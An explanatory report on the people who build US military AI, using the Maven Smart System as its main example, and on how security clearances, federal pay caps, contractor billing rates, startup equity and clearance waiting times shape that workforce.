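# How Pay and Security Clearances Shape Who Builds Military AI

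## Who builds military AI, and what do they need before they can start?

Military AI is software that uses machine learning or automated decision-making for military tasks, such as predicting when an engine will need repair, spotting targets in drone video or steering uncrewed vehicles. In the United States, the customer is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War. Five groups build military AI: service members, civil servants, and the employees of large contractors, defense startups and commercial AI companies. Their employers pay on very different terms, which affects who wants the work. Anyone who works with classified information also needs a security clearance, which is the government's decision that a person may see such information.

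### Five groups, one system

The Maven Smart System is a useful example of how these groups work because outsiders have described it more fully than most military software. The platform brings satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence onto one map, marks possible targets, and lets staff compare weapons and order a strike. The Pentagon started the parent program, Project Maven, in 2017. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quoted a senior official who put the platform's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Another official credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, so a mistake in how people build such a system can have wide effects.

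Service members defined the problem and tested the software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews to describe how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, shaped the Maven platform through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers began with simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets, while developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. Two officers directed much of the work. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman, set the goals, and Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran Project Maven and devised contracts flexible enough for the team to change direction. Some soldiers now build their own small tools on Maven and similar platforms. One gave past promotion data to troops preparing for evaluation boards, but the Army pulled it for a compliance review, DefenseScoop reported.

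Civil servants and officers posted to the same agencies fund the work, manage the contracts and do some of the technical development. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, two offices divided the work on Maven from 2022. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, produced the computer-vision models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licenses and managed the text functions, and in March 2026 it took over the whole platform. It is hard to tell how much of the code government employees write. The head of that office told the September conference that "we're developing those algorithms", but Probasco found several companies competing to supply the computer vision.

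Large contractors, often called primes, are long-established defense companies such as Lockheed Martin and RTX. Cukor described them as the suppliers of the weapon systems, with a separate set of fast software companies bringing algorithms to those weapons. They also do research. NGA's *Contract Announcements* record four research and development awards in January 2024, worth $794.1 million in total, to Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and two smaller firms. RTX's Raytheon business took part in Maven, but ECS Federal, a technology services contractor, coordinated the work. ECS found promising developers, signed them up as subcontractors and later dropped some. ECS's *The NGA Maven Program* (2026) still describes the company as the program's lead integrator.

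Defense startups, venture-funded companies that sell mainly to the military, tend to take a defined piece of the work. Enabled Intelligence labels images so that computer-vision systems can learn to tell objects apart, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. GovConWire reported that the company's NGA contract extends to Maven. Other startups build hardware, such as Anduril, which shares production of TITAN, an Army intelligence ground station, with the data-analytics company Palantir. Lawrence (2026), in *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*, reported that the Army's next order is for eight units over 18 months. Palantir doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups. It sells to ordinary businesses as well as governments, and it supplies Maven's interface and workflow under a contract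 whose ceiling passed $1 billion in 2025.

Commercial AI companies sell the military a version of what they sell everyone else. Amazon and Microsoft both worked on Maven, and Google was an early partner until it withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Anthropic's model Claude has powered Maven's language functions, such as answering analysts' typed questions. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks.

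Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies working on Maven, and interviewees suggested there might be as many as 70. Nearly a quarter of those she identified were less than ten years old, and just under half had fewer than 500 employees. Because so many companies contribute, no single employer's hiring determines the quality of the product. A soldier might discover a fault that started with a labeler at a startup, a model from a subcontractor or an interface from Palantir.

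### Three gates

To work on the classified parts of a project, all of these people need a qualifying citizenship or immigration status, a personal clearance, and an employer with its own clearance and an approved secure room.

Only US citizens can hold a clearance. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces this rule to Executive Order 12968. The government can grant a noncitizen a "limited access authorization", but it rarely does. The person must have an unusual skill that a project urgently needs, and the government must generally show that no clearance holder is available. Much military technology is unclassified but export-controlled, and any "US person", meaning a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, may handle it without a license. So a permanent resident can write unclassified software for a drone, but will normally have to leave the project once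 it becomes classified.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations and also clears companies, lists three levels of personal clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Investigators look into a person's life, and then an adjudicator weighs the person's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability against standard guidelines. The process can take months. Under the industrial security rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, Confidential and Secret clearances require the same tier of investigation, and Top Secret requires a deeper one.

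People need more than a Top Secret clearance to see some intelligence material. For sensitive compartmented information (SCI), they need separate approval from the authority that controls it, and some agencies also require a polygraph examination. Under the "need-to-know" rule, even a person with every approval may see only what the job requires, so two engineers with identical clearances may have access to different information.

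People who work at a company can get a security clearance only through an employer. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, the company decides which positions need one based on its contracts. It may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and it must keep those requests to a minimum. The regulation forbids using them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". So an engineer cannot get cleared first and then look for work, and a firm cannot clear fifty people in the hope of winning a contract next year. People who already hold a clearance are therefore valuable to employers.

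The employer needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that a company may do classified work. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, neither a company nor its staff may see anything classified until the company has one. A company cannot apply for itself, so a government customer or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. It must be a US-based business without too much foreign ownership or influence, and its senior manager and security officers must hold clearances themselves. It needs separate permission to keep classified material on its premises. Service members and civil servants mostly don't face these requirements, because the government employs them and owns the facilities where they work.

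Developers also need computers approved for classified work. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told the September 2026 conference that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers, and Harper reported that Mazol wants Congress to pay for government-owned ones. Installing software on a classified network also takes effort. Undersecretary Emil Michael said this was why the Pentagon could not easily replace Claude with another model during its dispute with Anthropic. He said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

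### Work that needs no clearance

A good deal of military AI work happens outside classified facilities. NGA runs an unclassified "data lake" for engineers and data scientists from government, industry and universities. In its 2025 description, NGA counted more than 200 users, who can train computer-vision models there on 1.4 million licensed satellite images. The agency also buys finished analysis commercially, and NGA (2024) named ten vendors for unclassified computer-vision services. For Maven, ECS adapted an unclassified network it had first built to share information in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, and the Army used the network to bring in companies new to defense. General-purpose language models begin as commercial products, and the people who train them for the commercial market don't need a clearance.

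The work that still requires a clearance is mostly the later work: training on secret imagery, installing software on classified networks, and watching how a system behaves in a real operation. Vincent (2025) reported that Maven was running in three security domains, which are networks the government separates by classification. If clearances are needed mostly for this later work, a shortage of cleared engineers would hurt testing and integration more than the writing of algorithms. This is an inference from which tasks involve classified material, and nobody has measured the effect.

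### A workforce nobody can count

Much of the worry about who builds military AI dates back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to study how AI affects national security. In 2021 the Commission concluded that the Pentagon's "talent deficit" in AI was among the greatest obstacles to making the country "AI-ready" by 2025. The Pentagon had already acknowledged that it could not yet compete with industry for large numbers of experienced AI specialists.

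The size of the Pentagon's AI workforce deficit is unclear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that workforce from January 2022 to December 2023. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to the workforce or which positions required AI skills. The department therefore could not assess the workforce it had or forecast the one it would need.

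The government normally counts an occupation by its job series, a numbered category such as 1560 for data science, but there is no series for AI. A 2020 law required the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, to create one or update an existing one by June 2022. The agency found that AI work was spread across many occupations and decided to write guidance instead. In a small Pentagon survey, about a quarter of the 93 civilians who said they did AI work were operations researchers, and the rest included computer scientists, information technology specialists and meteorologists. The survey was not representative, but it is enough to show that a search by job title would miss people.

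The Pentagon's alternative was to define jobs by task. In September 2022 it adopted five AI work roles, each with a three-digit code:

| Code | Work role |
|---|---|
| 623 | AI/machine learning specialist |
| 672 | AI test and evaluation specialist |
| 733 | AI risk and ethics specialist |
| 753 | AI adoption specialist |
| 902 | AI innovation leader |

The Pentagon then had to load the codes into its personnel databases, decide what qualified a person for each role and update its guidance. When GAO reported, the department had not assigned those tasks or set a timeline for them. Agencies improvised in the meantime. Managers at NGA, for instance, could find AI staff by running word searches through personnel records. The missing definition had already delayed planning. Of 16 defense organizations interviewed in 2021, 11 gave it as a reason for not having started an AI workforce strategy.

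GAO recommended that the Pentagon assign responsibility for the remaining steps, set a timeline for them, and both align its personnel plan with its other strategies and use consistent terms for AI work. The Pentagon partially agreed with all three recommendations. According to Defense One's *Who is an AI worker?*, it also objected that the auditors had conflated different ways of defining and identifying workers. GAO rejected the objection, noting that the department had not explained where the confusion lay.

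GAO's tracker lists all three recommendations as open, though it counts the one on the personnel plan as partially addressed. In an August 2024 plan, the Pentagon promised to code the work roles by September 2026, but said it would need more money to finish. It also promised to complete its actions on assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027. The coding deadline has passed, but GAO's latest entries are from September 2025, when the Pentagon had sent nothing further, so they don't show whether the Pentagon met it.

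Even a finished count would leave out most of the builders described above, including the engineers at Palantir, ECS and Anduril, because GAO's term "AI workforce" covers only civilian employees and service members. The Commission's diagnosis may well be correct, but it is a judgment that no one can yet check against a head count. Without that count, there are also no official vacancy or resignation rates for military AI as a whole, so the evidence on pay and clearances has to come from related groups such as cyber specialists, software engineers or cleared workers in general.

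### How pay and clearances could affect safety

Safety culture means the shared habits by which an organization finds, reports and fixes hazards, even when that takes extra time or money. The Maven case includes two such habits, though Probasco was studying innovation and did not set out to assess safety. The program hired a separate company, the MORSE Corporation, to test the software continuously, and soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy had dropped.

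Pay and clearances could affect habits like these in at least five ways. All five are hypotheses, and most could either strengthen or weaken the habits.

Low government pay may deter experienced engineers who have seen systems fail and know where to look for problems, and the citizenship rule excludes many others regardless of what pay they would accept. But low pay could also select for people who care about the mission. Developers on Maven told Probasco they were proud to work with the soldiers, and some companies took part at a loss.

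Retention matters because much safety knowledge is held in employees' memories, such as which sensor misreads snow or which shortcut caused trouble two years ago. Teams lose that knowledge when people leave for better offers. A clearance may encourage people to stay, since it is most valuable to someone who remains in cleared work, but it could also keep people in jobs they no longer do well.

Employers also differ in what they reward. Startups often give staff equity, meaning shares or options that they earn over several years and whose value depends on the company's. An engineer who holds equity gains when the company wins a contract, and may be slower to report a flaw that would delay one. But the engineer also loses money if a fatal accident puts the company out of business. A civil servant on a fixed salary has neither incentive, and may get no reward for finding the flaw.

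Who can test a military AI system depends on both pay and access. Testers who cannot see the classified data cannot judge how a system performs on it, so clearance rules reduce the number of possible testers and exclude most academics. If companies also outbid the government for the best testers, officials may have to accept a product from people who understand it better than they do. The Pentagon has one job code for test specialists and another for risk and ethics specialists, but when GAO reported, the Pentagon could not determine how many of either it employed.

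Finally, pay and clearances affect how free engineers are to object. An engineer whose livelihood depends on a clearance may fear losing it after a dispute with a manager, and secrecy law limits whom they can tell. Money can make objecting easier or harder. Someone with savings and a standing offer from a commercial company can afford to refuse an order or resign, while someone waiting for shares to vest may keep quiet for another year.

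## How much less does military AI work pay?

A mid-career software engineer who takes a Pentagon job in 2026 can expect a salary about 14% to 25% below what Anduril advertises for comparable work. The leading AI companies pay far more than either, much of it in shares. On average, large contractors pay cleared staff only slightly more than the government does, so whether defense pays less depends on which employers are compared.

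The pay gap also depends on what counts as pay. Base salary is a fixed yearly amount, while total pay adds bonuses, retirement contributions and equity. A civil servant's pay is nearly all salary, but an engineer at OpenAI may receive most of theirs in shares. Comparing base salaries therefore understates the gap, and comparing total pay requires guessing what the shares will be worth.

### What employers advertise

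In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon advertised software engineering jobs paying $125,776 to $197,200 a year through a recruiting campaign called War Force. The jobs were at GS-14, a senior grade on the main civil service scale. Experience deploying AI models would count toward qualifying, according to USAJOBS, the federal hiring site. Each job would last two years, could be extended to four, and gave no right to federal employment afterward.

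A second job, USAJOBS's *Mission Engineer*, is open to applicants until December 22, 2026. It offers $143,913 to $187,093 in Washington, also for two years, and requires a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. The engineers will write C++ simulations of sensors, missiles and aircraft, so the job is a better comparison for software engineering than for machine learning. In August, the Chief Digital and AI Office, which now runs Maven, offered a slightly higher maximum, with a range of $139,395 to $197,200, in CDAO's *Senior Cloud Engineer* (2026).

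Anduril pays more. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in the company, lists a software engineer job there at $166,000 to $220,000 in Seattle and a senior one at $190,000 to $252,000 in Colorado. A third Anduril posting, copied on the job board Zero G Talent, offers $191,000 to $253,000. That range is base salary only, and Anduril adds equity to most full-time offers. Among the large contractors, Northrop Grumman advertised a senior staff software engineer job at $157,800 to $289,200 (Reyes, 2026, *Anduril hardware engineers earn up to $272,000*).

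| Employer and job | Advertised salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, War Force engineer | $125,776–$197,200 | $161,488 |
| Pentagon, Mission Engineer | $143,913–$187,093 | $165,503 |
| Pentagon AI office, senior cloud engineer | $139,395–$197,200 | $168,298 |
| Anduril, software engineer | $166,000–$220,000 | $193,000 |
| Anduril, senior software engineer | $190,000–$252,000 | $221,000 |
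| Northrop Grumman, senior staff software engineer | $157,800–$289,200 | $223,500 |

The Northrop job is for "senior staff," probably a step or two above mid-career, so its pay likely overstates what contractors offer mid-career workers. *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (ClearanceJobs, 2026), a survey of 11,533 cleared workers, gives more typical figures. Software specialists reported average total pay of $155,223 in 2025, and data scientists reported $143,365. About two-thirds of all respondents worked for contractors.

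All of these samples are biased. An advertised range shows what an employer is prepared to offer, but most hires may end up in one part of it. Anduril is also among the best-funded defense startups, so a 30-person company may pay much less. ClearanceJobs relied on volunteers and dropped anyone who reported more than $400,000, which excludes the people whose pay would be closest to an AI company's. Levels.fyi, a site where technology workers post their own pay, covers equity, but people with impressive offers may be more likely to post them, and the site may value private shares at a price nobody can yet sell them for.

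The government sets service members' basic pay by rank and years of service instead of advertising a range for each job. A captain who trains computer-vision models therefore earns the same basic pay as an equally experienced captain who leads an infantry company. Both also receive food and housing allowances, which are largely tax-free, and some specialists get bonuses. To earn more without a bonus, an officer has to get promoted, serve longer or leave the military.

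Visa applications give a rare view of salaries at AI companies because employers must report the salary of any foreign worker they sponsor for an H-1B visa to the Department of Labor. *What top US tech firms pay their employees* (Nguyen, 2025) used those filings to report base salaries of up to $530,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and up to $690,000 for research engineers at Anthropic. Software engineers at less famous startups worth over $1 billion commonly earned around $250,000.

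Stock can be worth more than salary. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock compensation in 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees. A few very large packages can raise an average like that, and Fortune described the fiercest bidding as being for fewer than 1,000 research scientists. An engineer who connects existing models to other software, as much military AI work requires, should expect less than the average.

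Pay at large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft is harder to compare because salary is only part of it. Employees also receive bonuses and shares that they can sell on the stock market once they own them. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* (2026) reports that total pay for top software engineers had passed $700,000 by around 2023.

### Why federal salaries stop at $197,200

The General Schedule, the main civil service pay scale, has 15 grades with ten steps in each. An employee's salary is a national base rate plus a locality payment, a percentage of the base rate that is higher where other employers pay more. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* lists a locality payment of 33.94% for Washington, which brings a GS-14 salary there to between $143,913 and $187,093, exactly the Mission Engineer's range. The War Force range starts lower because it includes places with a locality payment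 of about 17%.

It ends higher because some cities have larger payments. San Francisco's is 46.34%, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF*. Added to the base rate, that would give a GS-14 at the top step about $204,400. But federal law caps General Schedule salaries at $197,200 in 2026, the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, which is the pay scale for senior political appointees.

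The pay ceiling matters most for the most experienced people. In Washington, a GS-15 reaches it at step 6, so the four remaining step increases add nothing to their pay. Without the ceiling, the top step would pay about $220,000. As engineers become more valuable, their managers therefore have less room to counter an offer from Anduril.

Some defense offices use broad pay bands, such as the Mission Engineer's NH-4, instead of grades. These bands give managers more freedom in setting starting pay. The Pentagon treated the Mission Engineer job as equivalent to a GS-14, but the band goes higher. Monster's *Supervisory General Engineer* (2026) reproduces a Pentagon posting for another NH-4 job that pays up to $197,200. Managers using these bands still face the same pay ceiling. Congress has allowed higher pay for some specialists, but neither of the two jobs above offers it.

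Federal salaries are also rising slowly. The General Schedule went up by 1% in January 2026, and My Federal Retirement projects no general increase in 2027, although the government has not yet issued the official tables. An engineer who starts a two-year job now probably can't count on a general increase.

### What contractors can charge

Contractors have no pay scale to follow, but the government can still limit what they pay. On many service contracts, it pays a fixed hourly rate for each type of worker, and that rate has to cover salary, benefits, offices, managers and profit. Suppose a contract sets $160 an hour for a software engineer who works 1,880 billable hours a year, so the company receives $300,800. If half of that covers everything except the salary, the company can pay the engineer about $150,000. If it agrees to pay $180,000 instead, the extra $30,000 comes out of profit until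 the company can negotiate a higher rate.

Fixed contract rates do seem to hold salaries down. ClearanceJobs found that they were one of the most common explanations among cleared workers whose pay stayed the same in 2025. But only 12% of all respondents had flat pay, and 70% had received a raise.

A change in how the government buys may loosen the constraint on pay. According to the FAR Council's *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (2026), an executive order of April 30, 2026 made fixed-price contracts the default. A company that sells a finished product for a fixed price can hire three expensive engineers instead of six cheaper ones and keep any savings. But it also bears the loss if the work takes longer than planned, so it has a reason to be careful with salaries. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

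When the government reimburses a contractor's costs, Congress limits how much of one employee's pay the company can charge to the government. The limit started at $487,000 under a 2013 law and rises each year with an index of labor costs. It was $671,000 for 2025, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). Two consultants, Shire and Buchanan (2026), calculate in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* that it should be $695,000 for 2026.

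The limit applies to how much of an employee's pay the government will reimburse. A company may pay an engineer $1 million, but it has to cover anything above the limit itself. The limit covers salary, bonuses and deferred pay. The head of an agency can approve narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. Auditors can also reject pay below the limit if they think it is unreasonable for the job.

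The limit can't explain what mid-career engineers at contractors earn, since even the top of Northrop's range is less than half the limit. It would matter if a contractor tried to hire one of Anthropic's best-paid researchers, whose salary alone could almost reach it. Hourly rates and ordinary competition are more likely to explain everyone else's pay.

### How equity pay works

A startup can offer employees a share of its future value, which neither the government nor a billing rate allows. This equity commonly vests over four years, often with a first portion after one year and smaller portions each month or quarter after that. On that schedule, someone with a $200,000 grant would keep none of it if they left after 11 months and half if they left after two years.

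The value of a grant also depends on whether it consists of shares or options. A share has value as long as the company does. An option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants it, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that price. An employee with an option to buy at $20 makes $30 a share before tax if the price reaches $50, and nothing if it falls to $15.

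Even a valuable stake in a private company may be hard to sell. Employees normally have to wait until the company goes public, is acquired, or arranges for investors to buy their shares. Until then, they can't use the shares to cover living expenses, and the shares may fall below the price set in the latest funding round. Outside investors also often hold preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their money before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Anduril had raised $11.5 billion by May 2026, including $5 billion that month, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *Software Engineer, Anduril Industries*. If its investors have that protection, employees could receive little even if the company sold for billions of dollars.

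Startup equity is therefore risky, and the risk may be increasing. In *A Tale of Two Markets*, FitzGerald (2026) described growing unease in defense technology despite record investment and valuations. Engineers therefore have good reason to work out what an offer is worth without the shares.

AI companies have used the same tools on a larger scale. To keep staff from leaving, OpenAI shortened the time new employees wait for their stock options and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (*Form S-1*, 2026). A listing would let employees sell their shares, though companies commonly make them wait some months first. An engineer comparing Anthropic's equity with a defense startup's should consider when the shares could be sold as well as the size of the grants.

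### What a clearance adds

Cleared workers with access to more sensitive material report higher pay. In the ClearanceJobs survey, average total pay was $107,439 for people with a Secret clearance from the Pentagon, $126,839 for Top Secret and $139,261 for Top Secret with SCI. People who had passed a polygraph averaged nearly $150,000, about $30,000 more than those without one.

Much of the $31,822 pay gap between Secret and Top Secret with SCI probably reflects factors other than the clearance itself. Intelligence work clusters around Washington, where cleared workers averaged about $20,000 more than elsewhere. People with over ten years of experience averaged $132,805, compared with $84,542 for those early in their careers. A systems engineer in Virginia with every approval may earn more mainly because of occupation and location.

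The survey's figure for people who had left cleared work for other jobs has the same weakness. They averaged $98,054, which ClearanceJobs took as evidence of what an active clearance is worth, but they may have changed occupation, moved to a cheaper city or started over in a junior role. Of the people who got raises, only 3% gave a higher clearance as the main reason, although few people gain one in any given year. *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* (2026) points out that federal wage statistics don't separate out a clearance premium either. Measuring it properly would require comparing cleared and uncleared engineers with the same job, experience and location.

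There are still good reasons to think cleared workers earn a premium. Employers cannot stockpile cleared staff, so an applicant who already has the right clearance saves the company a wait. If several companies want the same person, they bid up the salary, in principle until the extra pay equals what the delay would cost. Faster clearances would therefore reduce the premium.

In the civil service, by contrast, a clearance adds nothing to the salary. The Mission Engineer must be eligible for access to some of the most sensitive intelligence, yet the salary range is the same as for any other GS-14 in Washington. The Pentagon may add a recruitment bonus. An engineer who gets a clearance in a government job might have to leave to be paid more for having it.

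### Two years in three jobs

An engineer who already has the necessary clearance might choose between the government's Mission Engineer job, a large contractor and Anduril. For simplicity, this comparison assumes no raises and uses the midpoint of the government's pay range, $165,503, and the midpoint of Anduril's range for a senior software engineer, $221,000. For the contractor, it uses $155,223, the average total pay of cleared software specialists.

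The comparison assumes that each employer contributes 5% of salary to a retirement account. The engineer earns no traditional pension, because a federal pension generally requires five years of service and this job can last at most four. The comparison also assumes that Anduril grants $200,000 in shares that vest evenly over four years. That amount is illustrative, because the company doesn't publish the size of its grants.

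| Over two years | Pentagon | Large contractor | Defense startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $331,006 | $310,446 | $442,000 |
| Retirement contributions | $16,550 | $15,522 | $22,100 |
| Vested equity, at its value when granted | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$347,556** | **$325,968** | **$564,100** |
| **Total if the equity is worthless** | **$347,556** | **$325,968** | **$464,100** |

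With the equity at its original value, the startup pays 62% more than the Pentagon. If the shares become worthless, it still pays 34% more. The engineer would lose $100,000 on paper but still earn $116,544 more than in the civil service job, before taxes and differences in living costs.

Where an engineer starts in the salary range can matter as much as whether the startup succeeds. At $166,000, the bottom of the range for Anduril's Seattle job, two years' salary comes to $332,000, about $1,000 more than at the Pentagon. Almost all of the startup's advantage would then be equity, and if the equity became worthless, the engineer would have gained almost nothing by taking the risk.

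The contractor pays the least in this comparison, but that ranking could also easily change. If the engineer qualified for Northrop's senior staff job and received the midpoint of its range, two years' salary would be $447,000, slightly more than Anduril's without the equity. Someone with earlier federal service might also value the government job more, because the extra years could count toward a pension. But that pension would have to be worth about 35% of salary for each year worked to match the startup's pay if its equity turned out to be worthless.

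### Where defense pays less, and where it doesn't

Among workers with security clearances, government employees earn almost as much as contractors. Across all occupations in the ClearanceJobs survey, government employees averaged $124,404 in 2025, about 4% less than the contractors' average of $129,264. The gap had narrowed since 2024, but different people answer the survey each year, so the narrowing is less reliable than the finding that pay is similar.

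The same is true at most levels of seniority. The table below compares the survey's average pay for cleared information technology staff with Washington salaries at grades that people with similar experience might hold. The grade matches are approximate, and the survey includes government employees and people in cheaper places.

| Experience | Cleared IT staff, average total pay, 2025 | Federal grade and Washington salary, 2026 |
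|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | $82,753 | GS-9: $70,623–$91,815 |
| 5 years or more | $115,602 | GS-12: $102,415–$133,142 |
| 10 years or more | $147,300 | GS-14: $143,913–$187,093 |
| Manager | $168,028 | GS-15: $169,279–$197,200 |

The pay gap depends heavily on grade. An engineer with six years' experience who gets a GS-14 job through War Force may earn more than at a contractor, but one who enters at GS-12 may not. Official pay rates don't show how often agencies offer the higher grade.

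Defense startups have changed the competition for mid-level and senior staff. Anduril's advertised salaries start above the Pentagon's and exceed what the average cleared software specialist earns, even before equity. *Disruptors Are Coming After Defense And Space Talent* (2026), an opinion article in Aviation Week, warned that stock-based pay could also draw young engineers away from large contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing. Something similar may be happening in Israel, where a recruitment firm found defense startups hiring more people and raising salaries while other technology companies cut staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As AI hits software sector, defense-tech flourishes*.

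Defense startups now also pay nearly as much as ordinary technology companies. The top of Anduril's senior pay range, $252,000, is about what engineers at commercial startups worth over $1 billion commonly earned in the 2025 visa filings, though the midpoint of Anduril's range is about 12% lower. Someone who thinks Anduril's shares will do better than those of a commercial startup could reasonably expect to earn more at Anduril. The case for Anduril is weaker against Google or Microsoft, whose employees can sell their shares straight away.

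No defense employer in these figures comes close to matching the leading AI companies' top pay. An engineer earning OpenAI's highest reported salary would give up about $666,000 in salary, not counting shares, by taking a two-year government job at the federal pay ceiling.

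## How long does a clearance take, and what does the wait cost?

An engineer who needs a new Top Secret clearance for a job at a defense company waits an average of 243 days, or about eight months. A Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days. DCSA presented these averages at a meeting with contractors in September 2026, and ClearanceJobs published them. If the company pays the engineer $200,000 a year and has no unclassified work to offer, it spends about $133,000 on salary before the engineer gets a Top Secret clearance and can start work.

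The wait used to be much longer. A Top Secret clearance once took about two years on average, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing record (2024).

### From sponsorship to access

Suppose a contractor hires a software engineer to work on Maven's classified networks and sponsors them for a Top Secret clearance. The engineer fills out a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and arrests. Officials at five agencies told GAO that this usually takes three to ten days, plus two to five more if the applicant has to correct mistakes (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

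The company's security officer checks the form and submits it with the engineer's fingerprints. In spring 2026, investigating agencies sent back 2.9% of submissions for problems such as missing fingerprints or a request for the wrong level of investigation. Rejections took an average of 12.5 days to resolve, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's effort to reform vetting.

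Investigators then check records and interview the engineer and people who know them. An adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. The table shows the average length of each stage, with example dates for a Top Secret application that enters the system on January 4, 2027.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret | Example dates for Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days | January 4 to January 24 |
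| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days | January 24 to May 1 |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days | May 1 to September 4 |
| **Total** | **197 days** | **243 days** | |

Clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably 98% of the time, according to the head of the Pentagon office that hears contractors' clearance cases. He gave the figure in March 2026 to NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security. Before the government can refuse a contractor employee a clearance, it must give its reasons in writing, and his office reviews them first. The office reviewed 1,024 of these statements in a year and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. This review protects applicants from mistakes, but it can add weeks to a difficult case.

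Even after approval, the engineer may not be able to start. If the work involves SCI, the military service that controls the information must first accept the engineer's nomination and brief them on the rules. LaToya Coleman, who represents contractors on the committee, said in March that this was "still taking a lot of time," according to the NISPPAC (2026) transcript. Contractors had raised the problem more than a year earlier.

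A Pentagon official told the same meeting that an Air Force trial had cut the time it takes to get SCI access by 60% to 80%, recovering about $100 million a year in work that contractors could bill. If the savings were proportional to the time saved, the delays had been costing between $125 million and $167 million a year where the trial ran. DCSA's 243 days don't include the wait for SCI access. ClearanceJobs has also listed polygraph backlogs among the reasons that some Top Secret applicants wait a year or longer.

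### Ways to start sooner

A contractor's engineer may get an interim clearance, which allows access to classified information while the investigation continues. Under the rules described in Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, the government can grant one only if it has no adverse information about the applicant, and the clearance normally lasts no more than a year. An interim Top Secret clearance isn't enough for nuclear weapons data, NATO information or communications security material. For sensitive compartmented information (SCI), the controlling agency decides whether to accept an interim clearance. The government can withdraw an interim clearance, and the engineer can't appeal.

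DCSA doesn't publish how many contractor employees get interim clearances or how long they wait for them. A writer for ClearanceJobs has urged it to release both figures. Without them, it is impossible to know how many of the people counted in the 243-day average are idle.

Government agencies can let new employees start on a "preliminary determination," a quick decision based on the form, fingerprints and a few informative record checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* reported that about 80% of workers can start this way, though only half of agencies had recently supplied data. For the highest-risk jobs, the decision took an average of 24 days in spring 2026. But it doesn't allow new employees to read classified files, and some agencies still have long queues for clearances. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA has roughly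 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, reported that the government's civilian cyber defense agency had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September.

People who already have a clearance can move much faster. When they change jobs within the Pentagon, it takes the department up to two days on average to accept their existing clearance. The council has no equivalent figure for moves between departments. Agencies generally have to accept each other's decisions, according to GAO, but they can't always find the records they need. In a survey described by MeriTalk, 22 of 31 agencies named incomplete or poor-quality data as their biggest obstacle. So an engineer who moves from an Army contract to one at the Department of Energy can't count on starting in two days.

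### Why the published averages disagree

Published averages for clearance times can seem to contradict each other because they cover different sets of cases. For the last three months of 2025, ClearanceJobs reported that company employees waited an average of 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one, counting only the fastest 90% of cases. The latest average for Secret clearances, published within months, is 41 days longer, but it covers all cases, so the increase does not by itself show that clearances became slower.

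Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases lowers the average wait considerably. In spring 2026, DCSA's investigations for high-risk positions, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, averaged 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days for all cases. The slowest tenth must therefore have averaged about 217 days, since 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 217 = 82. The same adjustment isn't possible for company cases, because DCSA hasn't published both averages for them. Company waits may have grown since 2025, but these figures can't show by how much.

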